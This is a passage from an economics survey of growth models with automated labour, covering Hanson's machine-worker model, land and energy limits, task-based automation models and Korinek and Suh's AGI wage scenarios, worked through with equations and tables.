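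Growth after the switch also depends strongly on the sum of the exponents. Hanson raised all three by a fifth, to a total of 0.92, and lowered general technological progress to keep growth before the switch unchanged. The doubling time after the switch then fell from 18 months to less than six.

### Jobs that computers take over one at a time

In the simplest version of Hanson's model, machines become able to do every job at the same moment. The second version ranks jobs by people's advantage over computers. Computers do the share b of jobs where that advantage is smallest, and people do the rest. The jobs complement one another, so when a computer takes over one job, the work people do in the others becomes more valuable.

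At the border between the two groups, people are a(b) times as productive as a computer and earn a(b) times its rent. The number of computers per worker is

M/L = a(b) × b/(1 − b).

For computers to go from doing a quarter of the jobs to doing three quarters, b/(1 − b) has to rise ninefold. Hanson assumed that the human advantage is three times as large in the later job as in the earlier one, so M/L has to rise 27-fold. He calculated that this could take only four years.

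Differentiating the production function gives the growth rate at each stage, if the three exponents of the simplest version still hold in total and the interest rate is constant:

(1 − κ − 0.27b)g = g_A + 0.27(1 − b)n + 0.27bh + 0.27(db/dt).

Hanson's printed equation has an extra term that lowers growth when the human advantage at the border rises quickly. The term should not be there, because at the border output is the same whether a human or a machine does the job. The table compares Hanson's threefold difference in human advantage with a thousandfold one.

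| Jobs done by computers | Threefold: output growth | Threefold: wage growth | Thousandfold: output growth | Thousandfold: wage growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25% | 17% | −3% | 10% | 5% |
| 50% | 27% | −3% | 19% | 10% |
| 75% | 38% | −10% | 31% | 15% |

Going from a quarter to three quarters takes just under four years in the threefold case and about 15 years in the thousandfold case. So gradual automation spreads out the acceleration but leads to the same long-run rate.

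Hanson's third version separates hardware and software from other capital. Each job needs either a person with education or hardware with software, and only hardware gets cheaper at the rate h. When computers take over a job, hardware replaces raw labour and software replaces education. The growth formula has the same form as in the simplest version, which already counted education as part of K, but the wage changes at the border between human and computer jobs. If raw labour and education matter equally in a job at that border, people who are twice as productive as a computer there earn four times the hardware's rent.

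This version treats software like physical capital, with each machine needing its own stock, so it leaves out the advantage of training one machine and copying its software to the others.

### Wages, and consumption per mind

Before the switch, the wage is a constant fraction of output per person. Cheaper computers raise output and therefore wages, which grow by 2.8 percent a year in the simplest version. After the switch, the wage equals the rent of a machine worker, as in the robot models, but in Hanson's model this rent falls with the price of computers. A wage of $60,000 would fall to less than $2,000 in ten years.

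The fall might start late. In *Is a singularity just around the corner?*, Hanson (1998) assumed that people discount the future by 3 percent a year and have logarithmic utility. With those preferences, the interest rate would rise from about 6 percent to 47 percent when growth speeds up. A computer's rent would then double as a fraction of its price, which would offset two years of price declines.

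With gradual automation, wages grow at the rate at which a(b) rises minus h. Workers who lose a job to a computer move to jobs where their advantage over computers is greater. If that advantage increases steeply from job to job, wages rise for a long time, and in the thousandfold case they peak only when computers do about 94 percent of jobs. Once few jobs are left to move to, wages fall almost as fast as computer prices. Because the model predicts a long rise before the fall, a century of rising wages is not evidence that wages will keep rising. They could rise for ever only if people's advantage over computers in some jobs were unlimited.

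Wages could also keep rising if customers insisted on having people perform certain services. If this kept labour's exponent at 0.05 instead of zero, output would double every 27 months instead of every 18, and wages would grow by about 30 percent a year.

Hanson also calculated consumption per intelligence, counting people and machines together. In the simplest version, output grows by 45 percent a year while the number of machine workers grows by 80 percent. After ten years, the economy produces 90 times as much with 2,900 times as many workers, so output per worker falls to one thirty-second of its starting level. Output per person, however, grows by more than 43 percent a year. People who own a constant fraction of the capital get rich, while people who live on their wages become destitute.

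Hanson compared this with the economics of Thomas Malthus, in which population grows until incomes are barely enough to live on. *Economic Policy Challenges for the Age of AI* (2024) describes the preindustrial economy similarly: land was scarce and people could multiply, so an extra worker was worth little. Industrialisation made labour the scarce input, and wages rose. In Hanson's model, machine workers multiply far faster than people ever did, and their wage falls toward the cost of keeping them running. In a remark quoted in Bet On It's *What the Future Holds*, he predicted near-subsistence consumption for most future minds, though the few who were not robots might stay well off. The prediction about machines matters morally only if machines have interests of their own, which the model does not address.

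### How conservative the estimate is

Hanson called his parameters conservative because in his model technology improves at the same rate however fast the economy grows, returns to all inputs together diminish, and machines don't create new kinds of jobs. He relaxed the first assumption by letting technology improve with production experience, at rates that reproduce 4.3 percent growth before the switch. Lowering labour's exponent from 0.25 to 0.241, and raising machines' exponent by the same amount, then cut the doubling time from 16 years to 13 months. At 0.24 there was no steady growth rate, and growth accelerated without end.

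The learning version is a poor forecast because its results are extremely sensitive to an exponent that nobody can measure to within 0.01. But this sensitivity supports Hanson's claim that he had understated the effect of feedback between output and technology.

Diminishing returns matter just as much. Erdil and Besiroglu model a case without them, where output is A(L + P)^0.7 K^0.3, technology is constant and the price of machine workers never falls. Growth then depends on that price. They estimate that enough hardware to match a human brain costs about $15,000, and at that price growth exceeds 30 percent a year if people invest 20 percent of output. If matching the brain takes ten times as much computation, growth this fast looks unlikely at current prices. Their estimate excludes robot bodies.

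Other assumptions make Hanson's growth rate too high, at least for the first years, because real factories take time to build and machines wear out. His paper also cited a projection of historical growth, with a large margin of error, in which the world economy would start doubling every one to two years around 2025. That date has passed, and the world economy still takes decades to double.

### A fixed amount of land

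Hanson's exponents leave 0.23 of output unexplained. One way to read this is that production also needs a fixed factor. Trammell and Korinek follow him by adding one, W, which they call land for short:

Y = A·F(K, L)^a·W^(1−a).

F combines capital and labour with constant returns. The number of people is constant, A grows at g_A, and households save a constant fraction of output, so capital grows as fast as output in the long run. If capital can fully replace labour in F, then F also grows at the rate g, and land adds nothing to growth. Therefore

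g = g_A + ag, and hence g = g_A/(1 − a).

Before automation, only capital accumulates, so a is capital's income share, about a third. Technology that improves by 1 percent a year then gives the Solow model's growth of 1.5 percent. After automation, everything except land accumulates, so if land's share is 5 percent, growth is 1/0.05 = 20 percent a year. Hanson gets 45 percent from the same formula, with a land share of 23 percent and an effective rate of technological progress that cheaper computers raise from 1 to 10.4 percent.

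Growth stops accelerating because of what happens to Y/K. Without land, Y/K rises at the rate g_A for ever, and capital grows faster every year. With land, Y/K changes at

g_A − (1 − a) × (growth rate of capital).

When capital grows slowly, Y/K rises and growth speeds up. As capital grows faster, land scarcity increasingly holds Y/K down, and at 20 percent growth Y/K stops rising.

The approach to 20 percent is slow. Suppose capital already does all the work, is worth three years of output, and wears out at 5 percent a year, and people invest 25 percent of output.

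| Years | Output growth, no land | Land share 5% | Land share 23% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 4.3% | 4.2% | 3.6% |
| 50 | 9.7% | 7.7% | 4.1% |
| 100 | 19% | 11% | 4.2% |
| 200 | 58% | 17% | 4.3% |
| Long run | No limit | 20% | 4.3% |

A 5 percent land share makes little difference for the first fifty years, when growth is much closer to the accelerating path than to its long-run rate. The 20 percent and "no limit" results both apply after more than a century of growth that would transform the economy anyway.

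Land has a larger effect on wages. If capital and labour are perfect substitutes and technology raises the productivity of both equally, wages stagnate in the long run because extra capital competes with labour for the same land. If they are imperfect substitutes and only capital becomes more productive, wages rise when a is larger than ρ, or equivalently when the elasticity of substitution σ is below 1/(1 − a). This limit is 20 for a land share of 5 percent, so wages keep rising unless machines are almost perfect substitutes, but it is only 4.3 for a land share of 23 percent. *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* (2024) adds a fixed factor to a model of gradual automation and finds that wages start to fall at a lower level of automation than they would without it.

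The formula assumes that σ between land and the other inputs is 1. If σ is below 1, land puts a ceiling on output, as labour does in the CES function, and land's share of income rises toward 100 percent. Starting from a 5 percent share, the ceiling is 20 times current output if σ is 0.5, and less than three times if σ is 0.25. An economy growing by 10 percent a year would grow 20-fold in about 30 years. Output could rise further only if technology made each unit of land more productive.

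### The resource share of income

Eden and Kuruc (2024), in *The long-run relationship between per capita incomes and population size*, add up the income from fossil fuels, minerals, timber, cropland and pasture and find that it has stayed below 5 percent of world income, without a trend, since 1970. Capital and labour grew much faster than the use of natural resources over that period, so resources became relatively scarce, and their share should have risen if they were gross complements. Eden and Kuruc conclude that σ is about one, which supports the Cobb-Douglas form.

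But Eden and Kuruc were studying modest changes in population, and they warn against applying the result far outside historical experience. They calculate that if resource use per unit of capital and labour halves, the resource share rises from 3 to 30 percent only if σ is about 0.2 or less. An automated economy that grew by 20 percent a year would have a thousand times as much capital after 35 years. If resource use stayed the same, any σ below about 0.7 would raise the share to at least 30 percent, and the formula would then give at most 3.3 percent growth instead of 20. We can hardly distinguish 0.7 from 1 using evidence from the past fifty years, especially since, as Eden and Kuruc acknowledge, resource-saving innovation can hide strong complementarity.

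Their measure also leaves out the land under cities. Rognlie (2016) attributes part of the recent rise in capital's net share of income to housing. Residential land has become scarcer, and rents per unit of housing have risen by more than enough to offset the smaller quantity, which is how a gross complement behaves. *Redistributive Policies for the Times of Transformative AI* (2026) reports another difficulty, raised by Trammell and Patel, that the value of a site is hard to separate from the value of what people have built on it. The paper also treats energy as a scarce input that complements AI.

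In the model of *Abundance Is an Expenditure Condition* (2026), automation raises the rent of land, or of any other good in fixed supply, exactly when it reduces total spending on automated goods. If these goods become so cheap that people spend less on them overall, people use the money left over to bid up the price of land. If people instead buy so much more that their total spending rises, rents fall, so a fixed supply is not enough to make a resource's owners rich.

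### Energy and materials

Trammell and Korinek doubt that a hard resource limit will bind in the foreseeable future. They estimate that the sunlight reaching the earth's surface is more than 5,000 times world energy use. Rare-earth metals are widespread in the earth's crust at low concentrations, so miners could extract them as long as there was enough energy. Erdil and Besiroglu give a lower ratio of sunlight to energy use, about 1,100. They also find that only 1.5 million of the earth's 100 million square kilometres of habitable land are built up.

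The disagreement over sunlight matters less than it seems, because fast growth would reach either limit within decades. If energy use rises in proportion to output at 20 percent a year, it reaches the limit after 43 years with the higher ratio and 35 years with the lower one. At Hanson's 45 percent, it takes 19 or 16 years. Less energy is usable than either ratio implies. If solar panels covered all land and converted a fifth of the sunlight, they would supply only about 300 times current energy use, a level that growth of 20 percent a year would reach in under 30 years. Greater energy efficiency would postpone these dates.

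Such limits therefore allow a few decades of very fast growth but not centuries of it. Erdil and Besiroglu similarly estimate that land and energy leave room for output to rise about a hundredfold, which takes less than 20 years at 30 percent a year, and they think it unlikely that fixed inputs would prevent growth from reaching that rate. They started from a 40 percent chance that some new bottleneck would appear first, based on how often bottlenecks had stopped past accelerations. There is little evidence for that figure, since they count only about one such bottleneck since the beginning of agriculture, which was slower population growth.

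The speed at which people can bring resources into use limits growth sooner than the total quantity of resources does. In his 1998 essay on the singularity, Hanson listed land, raw materials, energy, waste disposal, distribution channels and regulatory approval as possible bottlenecks. For example, he wrote that almost free electricity generation would bring the economy little gain in the short term, because most of the price of electricity covers transporting it. He thought it unlikely that any single technology could quickly cause very fast growth.

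Machine workers partly answer this objection, because almost everything requires labour, including building power lines. But they would not speed up permits or make concrete set faster. Erdil and Besiroglu point to China, where output has grown by around 10 percent a year for long periods and by about 15 percent at most. The world would have to build factories, mines and power stations at twice China's peak rate to grow by 30 percent a year, and at three times that peak to grow by Hanson's 45 percent.

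## Production as a set of tasks: Zeira, Peretto and Seater, and Aghion, Jones and Jones

In Hanson's second version, growth takes off as computers move up a ranking of jobs. But machines have been taking over jobs since the first spinning mills, and income per person in the United States has grown at close to 2 percent a year since 1870. Models that treat production as a set of tasks can explain why automation has not accelerated growth so far, and under what condition it could continue for centuries without doing so.

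### Zeira's model

Joseph Zeira published an early model of this kind in *Workers, machines, and economic growth* (1998). Aghion, Jones and Jones, in *Artificial Intelligence and Economic Growth*, restate it with output as a Cobb-Douglas function of n tasks:

Y = A · X₁^(α₁) · X₂^(α₂) · … · X_n^(α_n), where the exponents add up to one.

X₁ is the amount of the first task that people or machines complete, and so on. One worker completes one unit of a task. Once somebody has invented a machine for it, one unit of capital can do the same. Firms spend a fixed fraction of their costs on each task, equal to its exponent. If α is the sum of the exponents of the tasks that machines do, the cheapest way of spreading capital and labour over the tasks gives, up to a constant,

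Y = A K^α L^(1−α).

This is the function in the Solow model, but α now measures how much of production machines have taken over. The Solow model's long-run growth rate with a constant population therefore applies here too:

g = g_A/(1 − α).

If A improves by 1 percent a year, output grows by 2 percent a year when machines do half of the work, weighted by spending (α = 0.5), and by 10 percent when they do nine tenths. Growth rises with α because some output is reinvested. A 1 percent improvement in A raises output by 1 percent, and eventually raises the capital stock by 1 percent too. The extra capital adds α percent to output. Some of that output is invested in more capital, which adds another α² percent, and so on, for a total increase of 1/(1 − α) percent.

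Firms use an available machine only if it costs less than the worker. Automating one more task is therefore profitable when K/L is above α/(1 − α). This is Sasaki's automation threshold, except that here an economy crosses it task by task. Zeira's *Machines as Engines of Growth* later based a theory of industrialisation on the same cost comparison. High wages encourage firms to use machines, and machines raise wages, but this loop starts only if the economy is productive enough. Monopoly power can prevent it by holding wages down.

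The 1998 article was mainly about differences between countries. Zeira found that adopting technology makes productivity gaps much wider, and the formula above shows one reason. A country with twice the A of another ends up 2.8 times as rich if α is a third and four times as rich if α is a half.

Aghion and colleagues point out that the model doesn't fit history. If automation raises α, the growth rate and capital's share of income should have been rising since the Industrial Revolution, but for most of the twentieth century neither did. Acemoglu and Restrepo answer that people invent new tasks as fast as machines take over old ones, which keeps α constant. Aghion and colleagues instead keep the set of tasks fixed and change how the tasks combine.

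### Paying to do without labour

In Zeira's model as restated here, α, the exponent on capital, rises for reasons outside the model. In Peretto and Seater's *Factor-Eliminating Technical Change* (2007; journal version 2013), firms raise α by spending output on research, starting from α = 0, where production uses only labour. Peretto and Seater object to models with an elasticity of substitution σ above one, such as Solow's and Pitchford's, because growth there depends on whether an economy happens to have a high enough σ, which research cannot change.

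Firms don't forget the old method when they learn a new one, so they can run two plants. The old plant produces A per worker without capital, and the new one produces A K^α l^(1−α) with l workers. Firms move workers between the plants until an extra worker adds the same amount in both. The new plant then has (1/(1 − α))^(1/α) units of capital per worker, however large K is, and total output is

Y = A[L + m(α)K], where m(α) = α(1 − α)^((1−α)/α).

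The multiplier m is 0.15 when α is 1/3, 0.25 when α is 1/2, 0.70 when α is 0.9, and 1 when α is 1. Output is linear in capital even while the new plant still needs people, because each additional machine can draw workers from the old plant. Diminishing returns set in only if the old plant runs out of workers.

If people save enough, research raises α to one in finite time. Output is then A(K + L), and growth slows toward the constant rate sA − δ. If they save too little, research and investment stop and the economy stops growing, as in the Solow model. Growth does not accelerate forever in either case, because A is constant.

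The model's weak point is its assumption that each unit of output spent on research raises α by the same amount, however close α is to 1. Learning to produce without labour therefore costs one unit of output in total. An economy of a hundred workers who each produce one unit a year could pay for it with 1 percent of a year's output. If the last steps toward α = 1 were much harder than the first, firms might never take them. Peretto and Seater also include human capital in K, so their firms learn to do without unskilled labour or land but still use skilled people, whose human capital keeps accumulating. This makes the result closer to AK growth with human capital than to an economy run by robots. *Factor Augmentation, Factor Elimination, and Economic Growth* (Seater and Yenokyan, 2019) combines the usual kind of progress, which makes labour more productive, with research that eliminates labour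 from production.

### Tasks as weak links

Cobb-Douglas tasks have an elasticity of substitution of one, so an economy can partly make up for too little of one task with more of another. Aghion and colleagues assume that σ between tasks is below one. The tasks are then weak links: the ones the economy does least of hold back total output. They number the tasks continuously from 0 to 1 and let machines do a fraction b of them. Capital spreads evenly over the automated tasks, K/b to each, and workers spread evenly over the rest, L/(1 − b) to each. Putting these amounts into the CES function gives

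Y = A[b(K/b)^ρ + (1 − b)(L/(1 − b))^ρ]^(1/ρ)

= A[b^(1−ρ)K^ρ + (1 − b)^(1−ρ)L^ρ]^(1/ρ).

With σ = 0.5, so that ρ = −1, and A = 1, this simplifies to

Y = 1/[b²/K + (1 − b)²/L].

Suppose an economy has 100 workers and 1,000 units of capital, and machines do half the tasks. Each automated task then gets 2,000 units of capital, each remaining task gets 200 workers, and output is 364. Doubling the capital stock raises output by only 5 percent, to 381, because the automated tasks already had plenty of capital. But if machines take over another tenth of all tasks, with the original 1,000 units of capital, output rises by 40 percent, to 510. Each automated task then gets a sixth less capital, which hardly matters, while each remaining task gets a quarter more workers, which raises output a lot because those tasks were short of labor.

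Automation therefore has the same effect as making workers more productive. The formula for σ = 0.5 is an ordinary CES function that multiplies labour by 1/(1 − b)² and capital by 1/b². When b rises from 0.5 to 0.6, labour's multiplier rises from 4 to 6.25 and capital's falls from 4 to 2.8. For any σ below one, labour's multiplier is (1 − b)^(−1/(1−σ)), which rises with b. Aghion and colleagues call this result surprising, since one might expect a new use for capital to count as an improvement in capital. The result matters because Hirofumi Uzawa proved in 1961 that growth can continue at a constant rate with constant income shares only if technological progress is equivalent to making labour more productive.

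### Two percent growth from automation alone

Suppose that people invent machines for 1 percent of the remaining tasks every year and make no other technological progress. The remaining fraction, 1 − b, then shrinks by 1 percent a year. At σ = 0.5, labour's multiplier grows by 2 percent a year, and so does output in the long run. In general, if people automate a fraction x of the remaining tasks each year, long-run growth is

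g = x/(1 − σ).

The closer σ is to one, the more growth the same rate of automation produces. Automating 1 percent of the remaining tasks each year gives 1.4 percent annual growth if σ is 0.3 and 5 percent if σ is 0.8.

The formula is an approximation that assumes capital is abundant. When b²/K is small compared with (1 − b)²/L, output is close to L/(1 − b)², the amount that the human tasks alone would allow. At σ = 0.5, the ratio of true output to this approximation equals the labour share. That ratio is constant in the long run, so the approximation overstates the level of output but gives the right growth rate. Automation is also worthwhile only if capital is abundant enough for machines to do more of each automated task than people do of each remaining one, that is, if K/b > L/(1 − b). Otherwise a worker is cheaper than a machine.

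The table starts with machines doing half the tasks. People invest 25 percent of output, 5 percent of capital wears out each year, the workforce is constant, and capital is initially worth 3.6 years of output.

| Year | Tasks left to people | Output (year 0 = 1) | Output growth | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1 | 1.9% | 93% |
| 50 | 30% | 2.5 | 1.9% | 87% |
| 100 | 18% | 6.5 | 1.9% | 82% |
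| 200 | 7% | 44 | 2.0% | 76% |
| 300 | 2.5% | 320 | 2.0% | 73% |
| 500 | 0.3% | 17,000 | 2.0% | 72% |

By year 500, people do only 0.3 percent of tasks but earn 72 percent of income because of Baumol's cost disease. Automated tasks are cheap because they are abundant, while the few remaining human tasks are essential and scarce. The long-run labour share at σ = 0.5 is 1 − (g + δ)/s, so workers earn a larger share in a country that saves more, where the extra capital makes automated tasks even cheaper.

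This no longer holds if automation is so fast that capital cannot keep up. Growth then comes from accumulation alone. In the example, that would take automating more than 10 percent of the remaining tasks a year. The next section explains this switch.

### Machines that cover more tasks and machines that get better

The table doesn't reproduce the stable American labour share of the late twentieth century. In the table it falls by more than ten points in the first hundred years. To see what could hold it steady, divide the income of capital by that of labour. With σ = 0.5, the ratio is

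capital income/labour income = [b/(1 − b)]² / (K/L).

Automation raises the ratio through b, while more capital per worker and better machines lower it. Better machines have the same effect as more capital because a machine that does twice as much counts as two. In the economy with 100 workers, doubling the capital (or the output of each machine) cuts capital's share from 9 to 5 percent, while automating another tenth of the tasks instead raises it from 9 to 18 percent.

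In 2024, Benjamin Jones (of Aghion, Jones and Jones) and Xiaojie Liu built a growth model in which technological progress consists of machines doing more tasks and getting better at the tasks they already do. They showed that the combination can give balanced growth, with a constant growth rate and constant income shares, even though all the progress takes place in machines.

The second force also helps explain the history of particular industries. Aghion and colleagues use their model to explain why agriculture's share of GDP keeps falling after farms mechanise. Automation alone explains only part of this. When machines take over a task in year 0 of the table, its share of spending drops to about a fourteenth of what it was, but then rises slightly, because capital per automated task grows a little more slowly than output. For farming's share to keep shrinking for a century after the first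 tractors, tractors have to keep improving, or people have to spend a smaller fraction of their income on food as they get richer.

At σ = 0.5, the two forces in Aghion and colleagues' version balance exactly only if machine productivity grows twice as fast as b, the share of tasks machines do. If machines do half the tasks and take over another half a percentage point a year, they must improve by 2 percent a year. If they do 90 percent and take over another tenth of a point a year, they must improve by only 0.2 percent. Because b cannot exceed one, keeping the exact balance means machine productivity can only quadruple between b = 0.5 and full automation. Aghion and colleagues call this balance a knife-edge, but add that something similar turns out to be the best choice in related work by Gene Grossman and co-authors.

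If machines keep improving faster than the balanced rate while automation continues at 1 percent of the remaining tasks a year, the labour share rises toward 100 percent. Growth still settles at 2 percent, because the extra improvement goes into tasks that the economy already does plenty of.

Growth accelerates if general technology A, which makes people and machines more productive at every task, also improves and people automate just fast enough to keep the income shares constant. Aghion and colleagues show that output growth is then g_A + b × (growth of capital). If capital grows about as fast as output, this is roughly

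g = g_A/(1 − b),

which is Zeira's formula with b in place of α. At 1 percent improvement in A, growth is about 2 percent when machines do half the tasks and 5 percent when they do 80 percent. The labour share doesn't change at all during this acceleration, so a stable labour share is not evidence that growth will stay constant.

To keep the shares constant, people have to automate a fraction b(1 − σ) × (growth of capital) of the remaining tasks each year. At σ = 0.5, this fraction is 0.5 percent when growth is 2 percent and 2 percent when growth is 5 percent, so the acceleration in this case requires automation to speed up. Whether it would depends on how research responds to profits, which Aghion and colleagues leave outside the model because they think economists don't know enough to specify it.

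### Some tasks always remain

In the table, output is finite at every date and grows at a constant rate because b gets closer to one every year but never reaches it. If machines stopped at 99.9 percent of tasks, output at σ = 0.5 could never exceed a million times the number of workers, however much capital the economy accumulated. If they reached 100 percent, output would be AK and could grow through capital accumulation alone, and any further progress in A would make growth accelerate, as in the robot models. Two economies in which people do 0.1 percent of tasks could therefore look almost identical, even if one would grow steadily forever and the other was a few years from acceleration.

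A constant rate of automation is a strong assumption over centuries. By year 500 wages are more than 10,000 times their level in year 0, which by Trammell and Korinek's argument makes machines profitable in every task that they can do. If the last tasks are still not automated, it must be because people can't automate them, and no growth model can establish that. Automating a constant percentage of the remaining tasks also means automating fewer tasks each year, from 0.5 percent of all tasks in year 0 to about 0.003 percent in year 500. That pattern is plausible if the last tasks are the hardest, but not if one general-purpose system could do all of them.

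The model also lets workers move freely between tasks. The whole workforce is spread over half the tasks in year 0 and over only 0.3 percent of them by year 500, so each remaining task has about 150 times as many workers. If most people could not learn the remaining jobs, labour for those jobs would be scarce, and output would grow more slowly than the table shows.

### How well the history fits

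Nobody has measured b, so the most direct test is to calculate what fraction of tasks people would still have to be doing. If automation accounts for all of the 2 percent annual growth in American income per person from 1870 to 2014, people should now be doing 13 percent of the tasks they did in 1870 with σ between tasks at 0.3, 24 percent with σ at 0.5, and 75 percent with σ at 0.9. These figures span most of the possible range, and none is obviously wrong. Much of what people did in 1870 was farm work and hauling, which machines now do, but people still cook, teach and nurse.

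Computers provide better evidence. Aghion and colleagues calculate that the speed of computation has risen by a factor of about 10¹¹ since the Second World War, but economic growth has not accelerated. If computation were a gross substitute for other tasks, this improvement should have produced faster growth or a much larger share of income for computers. In a weak-links economy, it makes arithmetic nearly free, but the other tasks still limit growth. A later section uses calibrated versions of this argument to make forecasts.

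The income shares fit less well. In Aghion and colleagues' reading of American industry data, capital's share has risen since at least 2000 in many sectors, including agriculture, car making, telecommunications and retail. In services such as education, government and health, it fell sharply between 1950 and 1980 and has since been stable or risen slightly. Automation in goods followed by automation in services would produce a similar pattern, but so would growing market power or weaker unions. Aghion and colleagues say that no conclusion is possible without more careful work.

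Robots should provide a sharper test of whether automation raises capital's share, because economists can count them. Car makers bought more than 56 percent of the industrial robots sold in 2014, and electronics firms, the next-largest buyers, bought under 12 percent. Capital's share in transport equipment, which includes cars, has risen in the United States, France, Germany and Spain over recent decades, but it has fallen in Italy and Britain since 1995. Across American industries, Aghion and colleagues found little correlation between the growth in robots from 2004 to 2014 and the change in capital's share. Georg Graetz and Guy Michaels also found no systematic relationship in data for several countries from 1993 to 2007, although labour productivity grew more in industries that adopted more robots.

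A missing correlation is only weak evidence against the model. Robots were a small part of capital in most industries, and with σ below one, an industry that automates a task and then buys better machines for it can end up with the same capital share as before. But a model with two opposing forces can fit almost any movement in income shares, as Aghion and colleagues' last simulation illustrates. They alternate thirty years of automation with thirty years without any, and let A improve by 0.4 percent a year throughout. This produces a period of high capital share and slow growth, much like the United States in the years before they wrote. However, they chose the timing of the two regimes, and they say other parameter values give a wide range of outcomes, so the resemblance shows only that the recent American record is possible in such a model.

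The historical record therefore supports the weak-links assumption better than it supports balanced growth from automation. Huge improvements in some tasks have not sped up the whole economy, as σ below one predicts. But the same would be true if people invented new tasks as fast as machines took over old ones, or if most progress had nothing to do with automation. These three economies would respond differently to AI that could do every remaining task. In the weak-links economy, only the human tasks hold growth at 2 percent, so full automation would remove that limit at once. If people keep inventing tasks that only people can do, each new task restores the limit.

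## Full automation on a timetable: Korinek and Suh, and Restrepo

In a weak-links economy, the limit on growth can disappear before machines can do every task. The economists Anton Korinek and Donghyun Suh derive this result in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI* and put dates on it. AGI stands for artificial general intelligence, which they define as AI that can do every task people can do. They break work into pieces much smaller than the duties in a job description and rank the pieces by the computing power a machine needs for each. Adding two numbers takes a single operation, while walking over uneven ground takes a great many, although people find it easy. The computing power needed for the most demanding task machines can do grows exponentially, as available computing power has, and b is the fraction of tasks below that frontier.

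### When workers stop being scarce

In the previous section's formula, where one unit of capital does the work of one person, machines do all the automated tasks. Firms will arrange production this way only as long as each automated task gets more capital than each remaining task gets workers:

K/b > L/(1 − b), or equivalently K/L > b/(1 − b).

Because the tasks are complements, an extra pair of hands is worth most in the tasks that have the fewest. While the inequality holds, those are the human tasks, so a worker earns more than a machine. Once b passes K/(K + L), the human tasks would be the crowded ones and workers would earn less than machines. Firms then move some workers into automated tasks until every task gets the same amount, K + L, and output is

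Y = A(K + L).

A worker and a unit of capital now both earn A, and output can grow through accumulation alone, as in an AK economy, even though people must still do some tasks. The switch comes at the same point however poorly tasks substitute for one another, because the condition for it does not include the elasticity σ.

The table shows the previous section's economy, with 100 workers, 1,000 units of capital, σ = 0.5 and A = 1, as b rises and capital stays fixed.

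| Tasks that machines can do | Output | Wage | Return on a unit of capital | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% | 364 | 3.3 | 0.03 | 91% |
| 70% | 719 | 4.7 | 0.25 | 65% |
| 80% | 962 | 3.7 | 0.59 | 38% |
| 90% | 1,099 | 1.2 | 0.98 | 11% |
| 91% or more | 1,100 | 1 | 1 | 9% |

Wages rise at first because automation concentrates workers on fewer tasks, which raises output as long as those tasks are holding production back. Wages later fall because each remaining task has more workers, so one more adds less. At σ = 0.5, the wage peaks when the fraction of tasks left to people is 1/√(1 + K/L), which is 30 percent here, and reaches its floor when that fraction is 1/(1 + K/L), or 9 percent. With ten times as much capital, the peak wage would be about 30 instead of 4.7, and the floor would still be 1. Stronger complementarity makes the fall steeper. In one of Korinek and Suh's examples,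 with the same capital per worker and σ = 0.2, wages fall by 85 percent as b rises from about 83 to 91 percent.

### Four scenarios

In the dynamic version, households choose how much to save, so capital accumulates while b rises. Korinek and Suh set the discount rate at 4 percent, depreciation at 10 percent, σ at 0.5 and η, which measures how quickly extra consumption loses value, at 2. They hold general technology, A, constant at 0.5. At the start, machines can do 60.8 percent of tasks and there are 4.6 units of capital per worker, which together reproduce a labour share of 66 percent. Korinek and Suh take the dates of full automation from Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, who estimated in May 2023 that AGI might arrive within 5 to 20 years.

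| Scenario | Tasks left to people | Result |
|---|---|---|
| Business as usual | Shrink by 1% a year and never reach zero | Output and wages both grow about 2% a year |
| Baseline AGI | Fall from 39% to zero in 20 years | Wages rise slightly, then collapse before year 20 |
| Aggressive AGI | Fall from 39% to zero in 5 years | Wages collapse after about 3 years |
| Bout of automation | Fall fast at first, but a long tail remains | Wages collapse, then start to recover around year 9 |

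Korinek (2023), in *Scenario Planning for an AGI Future*, gave each of the first three a probability above 10 percent.

After the wage collapse in the two AGI scenarios, output eventually grows by 18 percent a year. This is the rate at which optimising households increase their consumption when capital earns A:

g = (A − d − δ)/η = (0.5 − 0.04 − 0.1)/2 = 18%,

where d is the discount rate. To reach it, people have to invest 56 percent of output, well over twice the rate in the report's earlier examples. If they invested a constant 30 percent, growth would settle at 0.3 × 0.5 − 0.1 = 5 percent. The next table reruns the baseline scenario with that saving rate.

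| Year | Tasks left to people | Output (year 0 = 1) | Wage (year 0 = 1) | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 39% | 1 | 1 | 66% |
| 5 | 29% | 1.4 | 1.03 | 50% |
| 10 | 20% | 1.9 | 0.90 | 31% |
| 15 | 10% | 2.7 | 0.44 | 11% |
| 20 | 0% | 3.6 | 0.36 | 7% |

Output growth stays between about 5 and 7 percent a year. Workers stop being scarce just before year 16, when people still do 8 percent of the tasks. The explosive growth in the published scenarios therefore depends on very high saving, but the fall in wages does not.

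At the starting values, more automation would lower wages if the capital stock stayed the same. Wages rise at first only because capital grows, which requires investing more than about 26 percent of output in the 20-year scenario and 38 percent in the 5-year one.

Korinek and Suh prove that more saving cannot prevent the wage collapse, however patient savers are. If capital could adjust at once to every advance in automation, wages would rise without limit as the remaining human tasks became scarcer, then drop straight to A when machines could do the last one. Every possible path lies between this case and a fixed capital stock, and all of them end at the same wage.

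### A long tail of tasks

Wages need not fall if some tasks always remain beyond machines and the automation frontier advances slowly enough. In the business-as-usual scenario, machines take over a constant fraction x of the remaining tasks each year, so the threshold b/(1 − b) rises at the rate x in the long run. Capital per worker can grow in the long run at most at sA − δ, since Y/K cannot stay above A once machines do nearly every task and capital is abundant. Workers stay scarce if capital per worker grows faster than the threshold.

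With Korinek and Suh's parameters and their long-run saving rate of 56 percent, capital can grow by up to 18 percent a year. The long-run outcomes are:

| Remaining tasks automated each year | Output growth | Wage growth | Labour share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 2% | 2% | 57% |
| 5% | 10% | 10% | 29% |
| 9% | 18% | 18% | Falls to zero |
| 12% | 18% | 12% | Falls to zero |
| 18% or more | 18% | Zero | Falls to zero |

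Up to 9 percent, growth is x/(1 − σ), as in the previous section, because automation is the bottleneck. Beyond 9 percent, capital is the bottleneck, and faster automation slows wages without speeding up output. (The 2024 draft gives a labour share of one for the range between 9 and 18 percent. It must be zero, since wages there grow more slowly than output.)

A government that wanted the fastest wage growth would therefore hold automation to 9 percent of the remaining tasks a year. Korinek and Suh apply this rule to the baseline scenario, where it starts to limit automation in year 14. Wages then grow exponentially instead of collapsing, but the economy eventually gives up almost all the output that full automation would have produced. By then, a tax on a small part of that output would pay workers more than the rule does, so the rule makes sense only if redistribution is politically impossible.

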